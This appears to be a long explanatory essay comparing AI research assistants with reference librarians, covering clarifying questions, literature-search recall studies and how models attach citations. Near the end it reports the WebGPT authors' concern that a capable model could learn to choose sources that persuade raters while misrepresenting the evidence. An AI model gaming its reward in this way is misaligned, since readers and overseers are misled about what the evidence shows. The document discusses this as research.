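The penalty for a correction also depends on the product. In a quick chat, the person types another line. With a deep research agent, they may have to wait for a long report, read enough of it to see what went wrong, and then wait for another. If that raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5, guessing is worth only 0.8 even when the person catches every mistake.

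Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this reasoning into a working program called REVOIR. It lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the replies to possible questions and estimates how much better its answer would be after each reply. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is greater than a penalty for asking. Otherwise, it answers immediately.

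This differs from asking the question that would most reduce the program's uncertainty. A librarian may have no idea whether the tenant's flat had one bedroom or two, but the answer would not change the advice about cleaning charges.

In a simulated kitchen, an assistant had to cook to a user's unstated preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of them when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model from earlier research, trained specifically to ask questions, satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR built on a small model asked for less clarification when users could correct its answers, as the calculation above would predict. The other methods compared did not adjust in this way.

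Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers manually set the penalty for asking a question. A real assistant would have to estimate how much a question would burden each person, which is probably the hardest part.

### Why language models answer at once

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters rank several possible next replies to a conversation, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this procedure discourages models from asking questions, because a rater who sees only the next reply is comparing a complete answer with a reply that contains no answer.

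Suppose ten raters see the ambiguous request from the calculation above, and six of them have the more likely meaning in mind. If the raters choose between a clarifying question and a full answer based on that meaning, those six will probably prefer the answer. A model trained on the majority's preference learns to guess, even though the answer was useless to the other four.

Zhang and colleagues changed the rating method so that each rater replies to the clarifying question and sees the resulting answer before judging whether asking or answering directly worked better. The method counts how many raters got the answer they wanted. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model isn't rewarded for asking needlessly. To save money, the researchers simulated the raters, giving each one an answer that a human annotator had given to the same question.

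They tested this on factual questions that people had typed into Google, using three small open models. They scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when expected answers are missing or wrong ones are included. Among the models built on Llama 3, one that always answered directly scored 24.8. One that always asked a clarifying question first scored 30.9 after training on ordinary single-reply preferences and 36.5 after training on the outcome of the whole exchange.

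Some of that gain may come from the simulated users. Asking also raised scores on questions that the annotators had marked as unambiguous, which should have needed little clarification. The simulated user knew the correct answer when replying, and although the researchers removed replies that stated it outright, hints could have remained. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints.

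Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to choose between asking and answering, which was apparently harder than teaching these models to ask good questions. The choices of the version based on Llama 2 matched the human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognizing when its direct answer would be right.

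Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea from one later turn to several. During training, their system takes a possible reply, simulates how the conversation might continue, and scores the result:

reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − cost of the text the user must read and write + interactivity).

Another language model scores the interactivity. A clarifying question earns no immediate reward for task success, but it can still earn a high reward if the simulated conversation ends with a better document or program.

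In tests with simulated users, the resulting model did better than its base, Llama 3.1 8B, at writing, coding and mathematics. Its accuracy in mathematics was 16.5 percent, compared with 11 percent for the base model and 12.5 percent for the base model when simply told to ask questions.

Wu and colleagues then gave the model questions about short texts, a task it had not been trained on. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent for the base model. But it answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72 percent, down from 90. The training had made the model more likely to ask for clarification whether or not it needed to.

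### Search agents given vague questions

These experiments used small models that answered without searching. Search makes a misread request harder to notice, because the agent will still find and cite real documents.

Wen and colleagues tested this by taking questions from three research datasets and removing the kinds of detail that their junior researchers had tended to omit. DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both versions of each question. A model judge scored every answer against the needs expressed in the original question.

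On ResearchQA, the largest set, DR Tulu's score fell from 0.79 to 0.29 when Wen and colleagues removed all three kinds of detail. The other two agents lost a similar share of their scores. The reports now answered a different question, but citation precision hardly changed in the two agents for which the researchers could measure it.

One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug, to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu's answer was mostly about bleeding in the lungs. A doctor who left out that detail could check every citation and find nothing wrong.

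The agents rarely asked for clarification. When all the details were missing, GPT-5.4 did so in 13 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the question set, and the other two did so in 2 percent or fewer. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and went ahead, but these answers often lost more quality than those in which the agent showed no sign of noticing a problem. This may be because agents notice a problem mainly when the question is very vague, so it doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. A stated assumption also helps the reader spot a misreading, a benefit the scores don't measure.

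A large drop was likely, because nobody can reliably guess details that someone has deliberately removed, and the instructions didn't warn the agents that a question might be incomplete. Still, missing scope and missing technical terms generally hurt performance more than missing preferences, so an assistant that can ask only one question should probably ask about the population or period rather than the format.

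Deliberately misleading questions are harder still. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that each describe something obscure using only features it shares with something famous. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile and defenders try to stop it in the air. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a plastic puck, but the description also fits baseball. Agents could search or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details.

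GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, answering 13.7 percent of the questions correctly. Given the missing details at the start, it answered 67.9 percent correctly, and OpenAI's o3 did best with 71.5 percent. So the models could usually find the answer once they knew what the question was about.

They also tended to ask few questions. On a sample of 50 test questions, GPT-5 had up to 20 rounds for each but asked only about two clarifying questions, and it got 20 percent right. When the researchers forced it to ask at least eight, it got 40 percent right. But asking often isn't enough, since GPT-4o-mini used almost three-quarters of its rounds for questions in the main test and scored only 7 percent. In one failed attempt at the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions about features of hockey and then answered "Ice Hockey". It was only testing its own guess, as a librarian does when opening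 an interview with closed questions.

These scores overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues rewrote any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking, and people rarely describe what they want in a way that points to something else. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.4 was still reluctant to ask in the 2026 tests, which suggests that the habit persisted in later models but doesn't show how the newest ones behave.

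Commercial deep research products do ask questions before they start. Undermind advertises follow-up questions, as the nurse's example showed. Deng and colleagues, using OpenAI's agent as their example, write that commercial agents ask for clarification once and don't consult the user again after the search begins. On their test questions, OpenAI Deep Research scored 6.7 percent and Doubao Deep Search 10 percent, no better than the models in their own simpler setup. Wen and colleagues left out commercial products because their searches aren't visible. So there is little evidence about how well these products choose their opening questions.

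Taylor's librarians sometimes stopped the interview to run a brief search, then came back with a few results and asked, "Is this what you mean?" A single round of questions at the start also leaves out this check, which helps because people often find it easier to reject a wrong example than to describe the right one. A deep research agent could show the person a few results after its first searches, before it spends more time on the full report.

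### Whether questions annoy people

Marsteller and Mizzy looked at 270 transcripts from a library chat service and found only five in which the user reacted badly to a clarifying question. This is mostly reassuring, given the concern that people who come to an assistant for answers will resent being questioned. Librarians have had the same concern, especially about chat, where they assume that users are in a hurry. Transcripts can hide some irritation, though, because a person who has had enough may simply leave.

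The best evidence for AI assistants comes from Wu and colleagues, who had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the plain Llama model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants using CollabLLM were 17.6 percent more satisfied than those using the plain model and spent 10.4 percent less time on the task, so the questions evidently saved more time than they took.

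The model instructed to ask questions did worse. CollabLLM users finished 15.6 percent faster than users of this model, which implies that it was slower than the plain model. One participant said it "asked me the same questions over and over." So repetition annoyed people more than the questions themselves, and adding "ask clarifying questions" to an assistant's instructions could easily make the assistant worse.

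The study used a writing task, in which people expect some discussion. The participants were also paid and had to stay for at least eight turns, so the study can't show how many would otherwise have given up. Someone who wants a quick fact may be less patient. Asking is most justified in long research tasks, where a question takes little of the total time and a misunderstanding can waste most of it.

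Even CollabLLM sometimes asked for information that people had already given. Restating the request first, as the librarian did with the tenant, would help prevent this, because the assistant would have to review what the person had said before asking for more.

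## Searching the literature and showing the search

Once a librarian knows what a person needs, they have to turn it into terms that a database can match. For a serious research question, librarians try to find nearly every relevant study and record the search so that someone else can repeat it. AI assistants search much faster, but in most tests they have found less than half of what a careful conventional search found. The best result from 2026 was about 80 percent, by an agent that used a university library's subscriptions.

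### How a librarian builds a search

Suppose a cycling charity asks whether helmets prevent head injuries. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which try to find and weigh all the studies on a health question. Its training slides split the helmet question into three concepts: cyclists, helmets and randomized trials (Cochrane, 2022).

For each concept, the librarian lists every term an author might have used, including synonyms, plurals and other spellings. An asterisk covers different endings, so helmet* matches "helmet" and "helmets". The librarian also adds subject headings, which are standard terms that a database's indexers attach to a paper whatever words its authors chose. In MEDLINE, the main medical database, a first version might look like this:

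1. Bicycling (subject heading) OR cyclist* OR bicycl* OR "bike riders"
2. Head Protective Devices (subject heading) OR helmet* OR headgear
3. line 1 AND line 2

The search has no line for head injuries because each AND removes papers, and a relevant study may mention only "hospital admissions" in its abstract. Cochrane's standards for reviews also advise avoiding NOT where possible. Adding NOT motorcycl* to remove motorcycle studies would also remove any study that covers both kinds of rider.

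The librarian then looks at the results and revises the search. If they add a line for randomized trials, they will probably find almost nothing, since researchers can't assign people to ride without helmets. So they drop that line and look for studies that compare injured cyclists who wore helmets with injured cyclists who didn't.

One database is rarely enough. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021), a checklist for reporting searches, explains that databases cover different articles and index them differently. Road safety researchers may never publish in a medical journal, so the librarian would add a transport database and rewrite the query to suit its headings. The librarian might also follow the references in the best papers, which can lead to studies that use unexpected words.

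Under the 16-item checklist, reviewers should name each database and its platform, justify any limits on the search, give the date of each search and the number of records it returned, and include every query "copied and pasted exactly as run". Another librarian can then rerun the search or notice a missing synonym. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research in which only 64 percent of reviews with a librarian co-author had reproducible searches.

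The librarian should explain the sources and search terms to the charity, as RUSA's guidelines recommend, even though the charity doesn't need a 16-item record. The reason given in RUSA's 2022 draft was that people should be able to follow the search and replicate it on their own. An explanation also lets the charity correct the search. If the librarian mentions searching for bicycles, the charity can reply that it cares about electric scooters too.

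### How an assistant searches

An assistant that searches by meaning doesn't need a list of synonyms. It compares the embedding of the question, q, with the stored embedding, p, of each passage in its index. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A result closer to 1 should mean that the two texts are more alike in meaning. A passage about "headgear for bike riders" can score high when compared with a question about cyclists' helmets, even if the two share no words.

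The drawback is that the program scores every passage and has to cut off the list somewhere. If a relevant paper falls just below the cutoff, the user never sees it and can't easily find out why. A Boolean query either matches a record or doesn't, and anyone who reads the query can see why it missed a paper.

Many assistants then rerank the results with a second, slower model, which reads the question together with each top passage and puts the passages in a better order. Reranking can move a good paper from 80th place to second, but it can't recover one that the first stage left out.

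Agents can also do some of what librarians do by hand. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that starts from a full paper and repeatedly follows references. It found about ten times the share of target papers that plain searches did. Language models can also write keyword queries, and librarians have started using them for this. Chiang and James, two librarians at the University of Calgary, give the example of a student interested in "sustainable plastics", for whom Microsoft's Copilot might suggest "biopolymers", "circular economy" or "life-cycle assessment". A librarian would still want to check such a list, because searching for "circular economy" on its own would bring in many papers unrelated to plastics.

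A search method can find only what the index contains. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports searches for "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which covers full text, returned 183.

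### Search sensitivity and precision

Search sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of all relevant studies that a search finds. Precision is the share of returned records that are relevant. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) measured both for a review of the harms of vaping in young people. The conventional search and the AI tool Elicit together found 58 relevant publications.

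- The conventional search returned 381 records, of which 56 were relevant. Its sensitivity was 56/58 = 96.6 percent and its precision 56/381 = 14.7 percent.
- Elicit selected 38 records, of which 16 were relevant. Its sensitivity was 16/58 = 27.6 percent and its precision 16/38 = 42.1 percent.

The 58 can't include anything that both searches missed, so the true sensitivity of each may be lower.

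Low precision means more records to read. The conventional search for another of the reviews, on breast reconstruction, returned 6,308 records, or 154 for each relevant one. According to the Cochrane Handbook, quoted in the University of Newcastle's *develop a search strategy*, a person can screen roughly 500 to 1,000 abstracts in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 6,308 records would take between 6 and 13 days. Reviewers accept this because discarding an irrelevant record takes seconds, and they cannot assess a study that the search missed.

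### Elicit against four conventional searches

Lau and Golder entered the questions from four finished health reviews into the paid version of Elicit in February and March 2025. Each time, Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and screened them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review.

| Review | Sensitivity: Elicit | Sensitivity: conventional | Precision: Elicit | Precision: conventional |
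|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% |
| Physical activity | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Fertility treatment | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% |

Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5 percent, far below the 90 percent that Lau and Golder give as the minimum for a systematic review. They call its average precision of 41.8 percent "impressively high" compared with 7.55 percent for the conventional searches.

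That comparison unfairly favors Elicit, because its precision was calculated after screening and the conventional searches' precision was calculated before. By Lau and Golder's counts, Elicit's four lists of 500 papers contained at least 27, 24, 40 and 24 relevant ones before screening, which gives an average precision of about 6 percent and an average sensitivity of about 56 percent. Elicit's unscreened results therefore had about the same share of irrelevant papers as the conventional ones and far fewer of the relevant studies. Screening saved people a lot of reading, but it also discarded 34 studies that belonged in the reviews.

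Some of the screening was clearly wrong. Elicit accepted nine studies from before 2015 although the criteria excluded them. It also treated two copies of one paper as different studies, rejecting one with a score of 4.1 and accepting the other with 4.8.

On average, about 81 percent of the studies that Elicit missed were in Semantic Scholar, the database it searches, so gaps in the database explain only a small part of the misses. Elicit did best on fertility treatment, perhaps because drug trials have clear-cut criteria, and worst on the two public health reviews.

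Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed. Four were fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase, another large medical database, had indexed. This is a good reason to run both kinds of search.

In May 2026, Elicit announced that users could now run Boolean and subject-heading searches alongside the semantic one, and said the tool's recall was 95 percent, which would meet the 90 percent standard. Rerunning the two public health questions would be a good test, because the older version performed so poorly with vaguer criteria.

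### Results from 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarizes a continually updated review for a US health agency. The review's latest search, in October 2025, found 18 studies comparing automated searching with strategies developed by people. Median sensitivity was 17 percent and median precision was 7 percent. But sensitivity ranged from 0 to 97 percent, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool.

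Deep research agents did only a little better in *TaxoBench* (2026), which tested whether they could find the papers that experts had cited. The best of seven agents found 20.9 percent. In a later test, three newer agents found up to 25.1 percent, mainly because they listed more papers, which lowered their precision.

An expert's reference list is a questionable answer key, though. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a model judge rated only 51 percent of researchers' citations at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent of the papers picked by the best automated rerankers. The judge may have been too strict, since people have good reasons to cite a paper on another topic, such as the source of a statistical method. Either way, an agent shouldn't lose marks for failing to guess such citations. A systematic review makes a better answer key because its authors have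 written down what counts as relevant.

Al Kalbani and colleagues had an answer key of this kind, because one of them, Schultz, had already led a review that found 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume". In July and August 2026, the team asked five AI tools to find articles with that phrase. Two OpenAI tools did best: the coding agent Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. Gemini Deep Research managed 16, Claude Code 15, and the web version of Claude only 7. Together the five tools found 57 different articles. Precision was perfect for every tool except Gemini, which reported 35 articles but named only 16. High precision was easy to achieve here because an article either contains the phrase or doesn't.

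The team then ran Codex and Claude Code with the same prompt, once without a library login and once with the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79, which raised their sensitivity to 80 and 77 percent, respectively. One run per condition is very little evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain a jump from 15 to 79.

Besides paywalls, website blocks and scanned text made articles harder to find. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Codex could access the site and found eight. Wiley offers many older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a text search can't find the phrase in them.

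Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that lack of access limited the tools more than lack of ability, while Lau and Golder blame Elicit's searching. They probably differ because the tools faced different kinds of question. In 84 of the 102 weather articles, the phrase came up only in passing, so a tool needed the full text to find it, but then only had to match two words. Elicit could usually reach the records it needed, but had to judge from a title and abstract whether a study met a complicated set of criteria, and a library login would help much less with that.

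### Whether the same question finds the same papers

Two people who run the same Boolean query on the same database on the same day should get the same records, but two people who give a deep research agent the same prompt may not. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, gave seven agents the same prompt five times each, asking them to find the 19 papers behind a table in a 2006 review of how calcium binds to a heart protein.

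The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, found 53.7 percent of the 19 papers on average, but single runs ranged from 37 to 74 percent. With identical instructions, one user might have got 7 papers and another 14. The agent built on GPT-5.5 was much steadier, averaging 38.9 percent with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, but a steady agent can still miss the same papers every time.

In Elicit's 2025 version, Lau and Golder could see the screening criteria and the reasons for rejecting a paper, but not the query that produced the 500 papers, so nobody could inspect or rerun it. They consider this enough to rule out Elicit as the main search for a systematic review, whatever its sensitivity.

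A fairly simple way around both problems is to have a model draft a Boolean query, a person correct it, and the database run it. The model might draft a different query tomorrow, but the saved one still works and a librarian can check it. A log of an agent's searches would also help, although rerunning the agent could produce a different log.

### Judging the sources, including retracted ones

A paper that turns up in a search is worth using only if it passes RUSA's tests of accuracy, authority, currency, bias and coverage. For a helmet study, a librarian might ask whether other studies got similar figures, who wrote it, whether the helmets were like those on sale now, whether a manufacturer paid for the work, and whether it included children. The librarian can't answer any of these questions from a similarity score, which measures only how closely the text matches the request.

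Language models can apply some of these tests when they read a paper, but not reliably. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 weather articles and asked how central the Spanish plume was to each. All three recognized the 18 articles in which it mattered, but they also judged it just as important in between 40 and 79 percent of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing. Romanov and colleagues had seven models check whether ten papers followed reporting guidelines for experiments on lab-grown brain tissue. One of the ten was a concept paper, and only Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out without being asked.

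An assistant needs to check separately whether a paper has been retracted. A journal retracts a paper when error or misconduct has made its findings unreliable, but the text usually stays online, where a search can still return it. Copies that people downloaded earlier carry no warning. An assistant can avoid the paper only if its index records the retraction or if it looks at the publisher's current page, and a model answering from memory does neither. Readers can check this themselves by opening the journal's page for each paper they mean to rely on.

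### When a partial search is enough

Whether a sensitivity of 40 percent is good enough depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose a search has a probability s of finding any given study, and k studies would each answer the question. If the search finds or misses each one independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a search has an independent 40 percent chance of finding each suitable study, and five exist, it has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. A school nurse who wants to know whether anyone has followed children on melatonin for more than a year will probably get an answer. But if only one study has reported delayed puberty, the search has just a 40 percent chance of finding it, and the nurse could easily tell parents that no study has found a problem.

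Lau and Golder recommend Elicit for jobs such as estimating the cost of a review, checking whether there is anything to review, and finding a few good papers from which to build a proper search. Researchers took roughly this approach in the scoping review *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, using Elicit for a quick overview that they planned to extend with conventional searches. In one search for studies on young people, Elicit ranked 5,000 records and suggested 20, and a researcher checked all 20 by hand.

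The formula is too optimistic when searches tend to miss the same kind of paper. Al Kalbani's five tools together found 78 percent of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019. Missing older articles would hardly matter to the nurse, who asked for recent research, but it would matter a great deal to someone studying how meteorologists have used the term "Spanish plume", because the original review found that they had used it for different things over the years.

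A lopsided search can also distort a summary of the evidence. Suppose 12 of 20 studies found a treatment helpful. A search might find 10 of those 12 but only 2 of the other 8, perhaps because the disappointing results appeared in obscure journals. The assistant could then accurately report that 83 percent of the studies it found were favourable, when the figure for all 20 is 60 percent. Every citation would be accurate, and the reader could not notice the problem without knowing where the assistant had searched.

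## Attaching a source to each claim

A librarian who answers a question should also say where the answer came from, so that the person can check it and read more. AI research assistants do this by attaching citations to their sentences, and they do it far more often than librarians do on the telephone. But a cited source may not support the sentence it is attached to, and this mismatch can arise at several stages. In long reports, it seems to begin when a program combines material from several documents.

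### The rule at the reference desk

*Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (Agosto and Anderton, 2007) calls source citing one of the most basic rules of reference work. Without a source, people can't judge how authoritative an answer is or go back later to learn more. RUSA's behavioural guidelines at the time required librarians to name the resources they used and give complete web addresses, partly so that people could answer similar questions themselves.

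Under RUSA's looser 2023 guidelines, library workers should share and explain the search, but no item on searching or evaluation requires a full reference with every answer.

To test whether librarians followed the rule on the telephone, Agosto and Anderton called the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada and asked each one five easy questions, one a week. The librarians answered correctly in 117 of the 125 calls (93.6 percent), but in 86 calls (68.8 percent) they named no source. They gave a complete citation in only seven calls, even though a web address or a book's title and year counted as complete. In another 31 they gave a partial citation, such as "the U.S. Census Bureau", and in one they gave a wrong web address.

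The share of librarians who gave no source depended heavily on the question. It was 92 percent when callers asked for the date of Valentine's Day and 32 percent when they asked for the population of Montana, which hardly anyone knows by heart. Some librarians said "Let me check" before giving the date of Valentine's Day but didn't say what they had checked.

The study covered only five simple questions, asked twenty years ago, so it offers little evidence about research help. But Agosto and Anderton rightly point out that people call a library to have the librarian find an authoritative source, not to find out whether the librarian happens to know the answer. For both librarians and chatbots, answering from memory is much more excusable when the question is the date of Valentine's Day than when it is the side effects of a drug.

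### Supplying answers or teaching people to find them

For a long time, many librarians thought they should hand over the source instead of the answer. *Reference Theory* (Wynar, 1967) traces this view to Justin Winsor of Harvard, who wrote in 1878 that he preferred to give students a reference to a book so that they would get into the habit of using reference books. In 1911 John Cotton Dana argued that a library's chief duty was to teach people to use its material.

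James Wyer's 1930 textbook called this the conservative theory of reference. Under the liberal theory, which Wyer favoured, the library tries to satisfy every questioner. Moderate libraries did more than teach but did not try to satisfy every questioner.

Samuel Rothstein renamed the three theories minimum, middling and maximum in a 1960 talk, and was blunter about the reasons behind them. In *Reference Service*, he says librarians held the minimum theory partly because they believed people learned more by looking things up themselves, and partly because they feared running out of staff, being taken advantage of and making mistakes. He called the fear of making mistakes "errorophobia".

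The maximum theory rests mainly on efficiency. It holds that a librarian should do the search whenever the time it saves the client is worth more than the time it takes the librarian. By this reasoning, chemists should not have to do their own literature searches, just as they no longer blow their own glassware.

Middling libraries were inconsistent. Rothstein suspected that someone who walked in and asked for Babe Ruth's home run record would get directions to a sports encyclopedia, while someone who telephoned the same department would get the number.

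Rothstein supported the maximum theory and thought that instruction made sense only for students, because other people had little need for it. He admitted that the argument worked best for scientific research and that a full service would need highly trained staff.

An AI assistant passes Rothstein's efficiency test almost every time because it costs little to use and isn't limited by staffing. Only the minimum theory's worry about mistakes and its case for teaching students still apply. Citations help with mistakes by giving the reader a way to check the answer. They do much less to teach students, since clicking on a link doesn't show them how to choose a database.

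The profession has since accepted both approaches. In its 2025 competencies, RUSA says reference work can include instruction, which it distinguishes from formal teaching. Under ALA's *Guidelines for Business Information Responses*, staff should give complete and accurate answers where possible, and teach anyone interested in working independently how to use the sources. An assistant could do the same fairly easily by answering first and then offering to explain how it searched.

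### Medical and legal questions

Librarians are stricter when a wrong answer could harm someone's health or lose them a court case. Under RUSA's *Health and Medical Reference Guidelines* (2015), staff should find credible sources, show people how to use them and give complete and accurate responses when possible. They can help someone judge whether a website is biased, but they should not give medical advice, and they should never interpret or make recommendations about a diagnosis, a treatment or a particular doctor. Britain's NHS has much the same rule in *Dealing with enquiries*. Its library staff give information but not advice, and don't interpret what they present.

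A librarian can give a school nurse studies of long-term melatonin use and point out that one of them lasted only six weeks, but can't say whether a particular pupil should stop taking melatonin.

The rule for legal questions is narrower still. Drawing on forty years as a law librarian, Fox (2026) explains in *The Rules of Law* that librarians interview people with legal questions only to work out which sources they should consult, and don't supply the answer. Librarians may not give legal advice or choose or fill in forms for people, even if they are licensed to practise law. Fox recommends the policy of the Pikes Peak Library District in Colorado, which allows librarians to demonstrate, teach, locate and refer, but not to interpret, advise or make specific recommendations.

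For the tenant from earlier, whose landlord kept half of the deposit for cleaning, the librarian can find the law on deposits and a self-help book with sample letters, but can't tell the tenant that the charge is illegal or which letter to send. Under Maryland Courts' *Legal Information Service to the Public*, library staff similarly will help people search for form templates but won't say which one fits their situation. William & Mary Law School's *Library Staff, Legal Advice, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* allows staff to answer a specific question by telephone if the caller already has the citation, but only by reading the text word for word.

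The boundary isn't always this clear. The Self-Represented Litigation Network, which works on behalf of people without lawyers, notes in *Law Library Ethics* that every American state defines the unauthorized practice of law differently and that librarians can't always tell what counts as advice.

A retrieval-grounded assistant can hardly follow the strict legal rule, because its main job is to put sources into its own words. Under the law school's telephone policy, it could only find and quote text, like a search engine. That would be safer in one way, but it would leave many people without the help they need. Fox notes that many low-income Americans can't get adequate help with civil legal problems. An exact copy of a statute is of limited use to a tenant who can't understand it.

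Librarians also adjust the rule to the person asking. The Vanderbilt librarians whose summaries served as an answer key for GPT-4 write up medical evidence for doctors, who are trained to apply it. For a tenant, an assistant could quote the law, explain it separately in plain words, and say that it hasn't determined whether the landlord broke the law.

### What a source adds to an answer

If an answer comes without a source, the reader can judge it only by the general reliability of whoever gave it. Suppose an assistant gets each claim right 90 percent of the time and writes a report with 20 claims. The reader should expect two of them to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Knowing the assistant's accuracy doesn't help the reader find the wrong ones. With sources, the reader can at least check the few claims that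 matter most.

A source also contains details that the claim leaves out. The deadline the tenant had read online looked plausible, and only the website showed that it came from another country's law. Similarly, the nurse can open a study and see how old the children were and who paid for the research.

When an answer turns out to be wrong, a reader needs its source to tell whether the assistant misread good material or accurately repeated bad material. These two mistakes need different remedies.

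A citation's usefulness depends on whether the reader can open the source and find the relevant passage. A link to a 300-page report with no page number is only slightly better than no link. If nobody follows the links, they may do little except make the answer look more careful than it is.

### How an assistant produces a cited sentence

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant when a landlord can charge for cleaning, and its search finds three passages. (The law here is invented.) The program numbers the passages and places them in front of the model:

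1. The tenancy act allows landlords to deduct reasonable cleaning costs from a deposit.
2. A housing department guide explains that cleaning costs are reasonable only if the flat is dirtier than it was at the start of the lease.
3. A newspaper article reports that rents are rising.

The program also tells the model to put the number of the relevant passage after each sentence. For example, after writing "Your landlord can charge for cleaning only if you left the flat dirtier than you found it," the model has to add a passage number.

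The marker is a token like any other. The model computes

P(marker | question, passages, sentence so far)

for every possible marker, as well as the probability of carrying on without one. Passage 2 is closest to the sentence, so "2" is probably the most likely marker. The program then turns the number into a link to the housing department's guide.

This design gives good protection against invented references. If the model writes "7", the program can reject it because there are only three passages. The program also takes the title and address from its own records. But it can't tell from the number whether the model chose the right passage. In this example, "2" on its own isn't quite enough, because the guide (2) explains which costs are reasonable, but the landlord's right to deduct them comes from the act (1).

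The marker also doesn't record where the words came from, because the program doesn't track how much each passage influenced the sentence. A model can state a fact from its weights and then add the number of whichever passage looks most similar.

### Citing during or after writing, or quoting

Many assistants cite sources while writing, as in the example. The passages are in the model's context as it generates each sentence, so the sentence is more likely to match its source. This method also takes little extra computing. The usual failures are a missing citation, a wrong one, or a sentence that combines two sources but cites only one.

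Another approach is to add citations after the model has drafted the whole answer. The program splits the draft into claims and searches for a passage that supports each one. This works even when the model wrote the draft from memory. The danger is that the search starts from the conclusion, as it does when a student finishes an essay and then asks a librarian for references to put in it. If the draft is wrong about cleaning charges, a search through enough websites may still find one that agrees with it.

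In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues found that models that cited while writing from retrieved passages produced much better citations than models that answered from memory and had citations added later. Only the first group saw the passages before writing, so the result is good evidence against answering from memory but doesn't show that adding citations later is bad in itself.

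The two approaches combine well. Asai, He and colleagues described OpenScholar, a system for answering scientific questions, in *Nature* in 2026. It drafts an answer from retrieved papers, criticizes the draft, searches again and revises. It then looks for statements that still need a citation and adds one from the papers it has retrieved.

An assistant can also quote the passage directly, an approach similar to the law school's telephone policy. A program can confirm that a quotation is exact by searching the source for the same text, but it can't check a paraphrase this way.

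A quotation can mislead by leaving out a condition, as when "The landlord may keep the deposit" omits "with the tenant's written consent" from the end of the original sentence. It is also hard to answer a question about twenty studies by quoting each in turn, and sometimes no source states the answer outright. A sensible compromise is to paraphrase and show the quotation next to the paraphrase, so the reader can compare the two without opening the source.

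### Training models to cite

Telling a model to cite its sources only partly works, so developers also train models to do it. OpenAI's WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues presented in 2021, was an early example. They gave GPT-3 a simple text browser in which it could search, open pages and save quotations, which became the references for its answer.

Researchers first trained WebGPT to imitate people who answered questions using the same browser. They then had people compare pairs of answers, and used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

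The references were largely meant to help the raters, who would otherwise have had to research every question themselves. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that this creates a bad incentive, since a sufficiently capable model could learn to pick sources that raters find convincing even when those sources don't fairly represent the evidence.

DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) had a stricter rule for quotations, which forced the model to copy its evidence word for word from a retrieved page. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite's answers met both criteria for 80 percent of a set of factual questions and 67 percent of a set that asked for explanations. But a supported answer can still be false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's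 slogan.

Both projects relied on human raters, who are slow and expensive. Later methods mostly replace them with automatic checks. For *LongCite*, published in 2025, Jiajie Zhang and colleagues had an existing model answer questions about long documents and then find the sentences that supported each statement. They discarded answers with too few citations and trained smaller models on the remaining examples, which numbered about 45,000.

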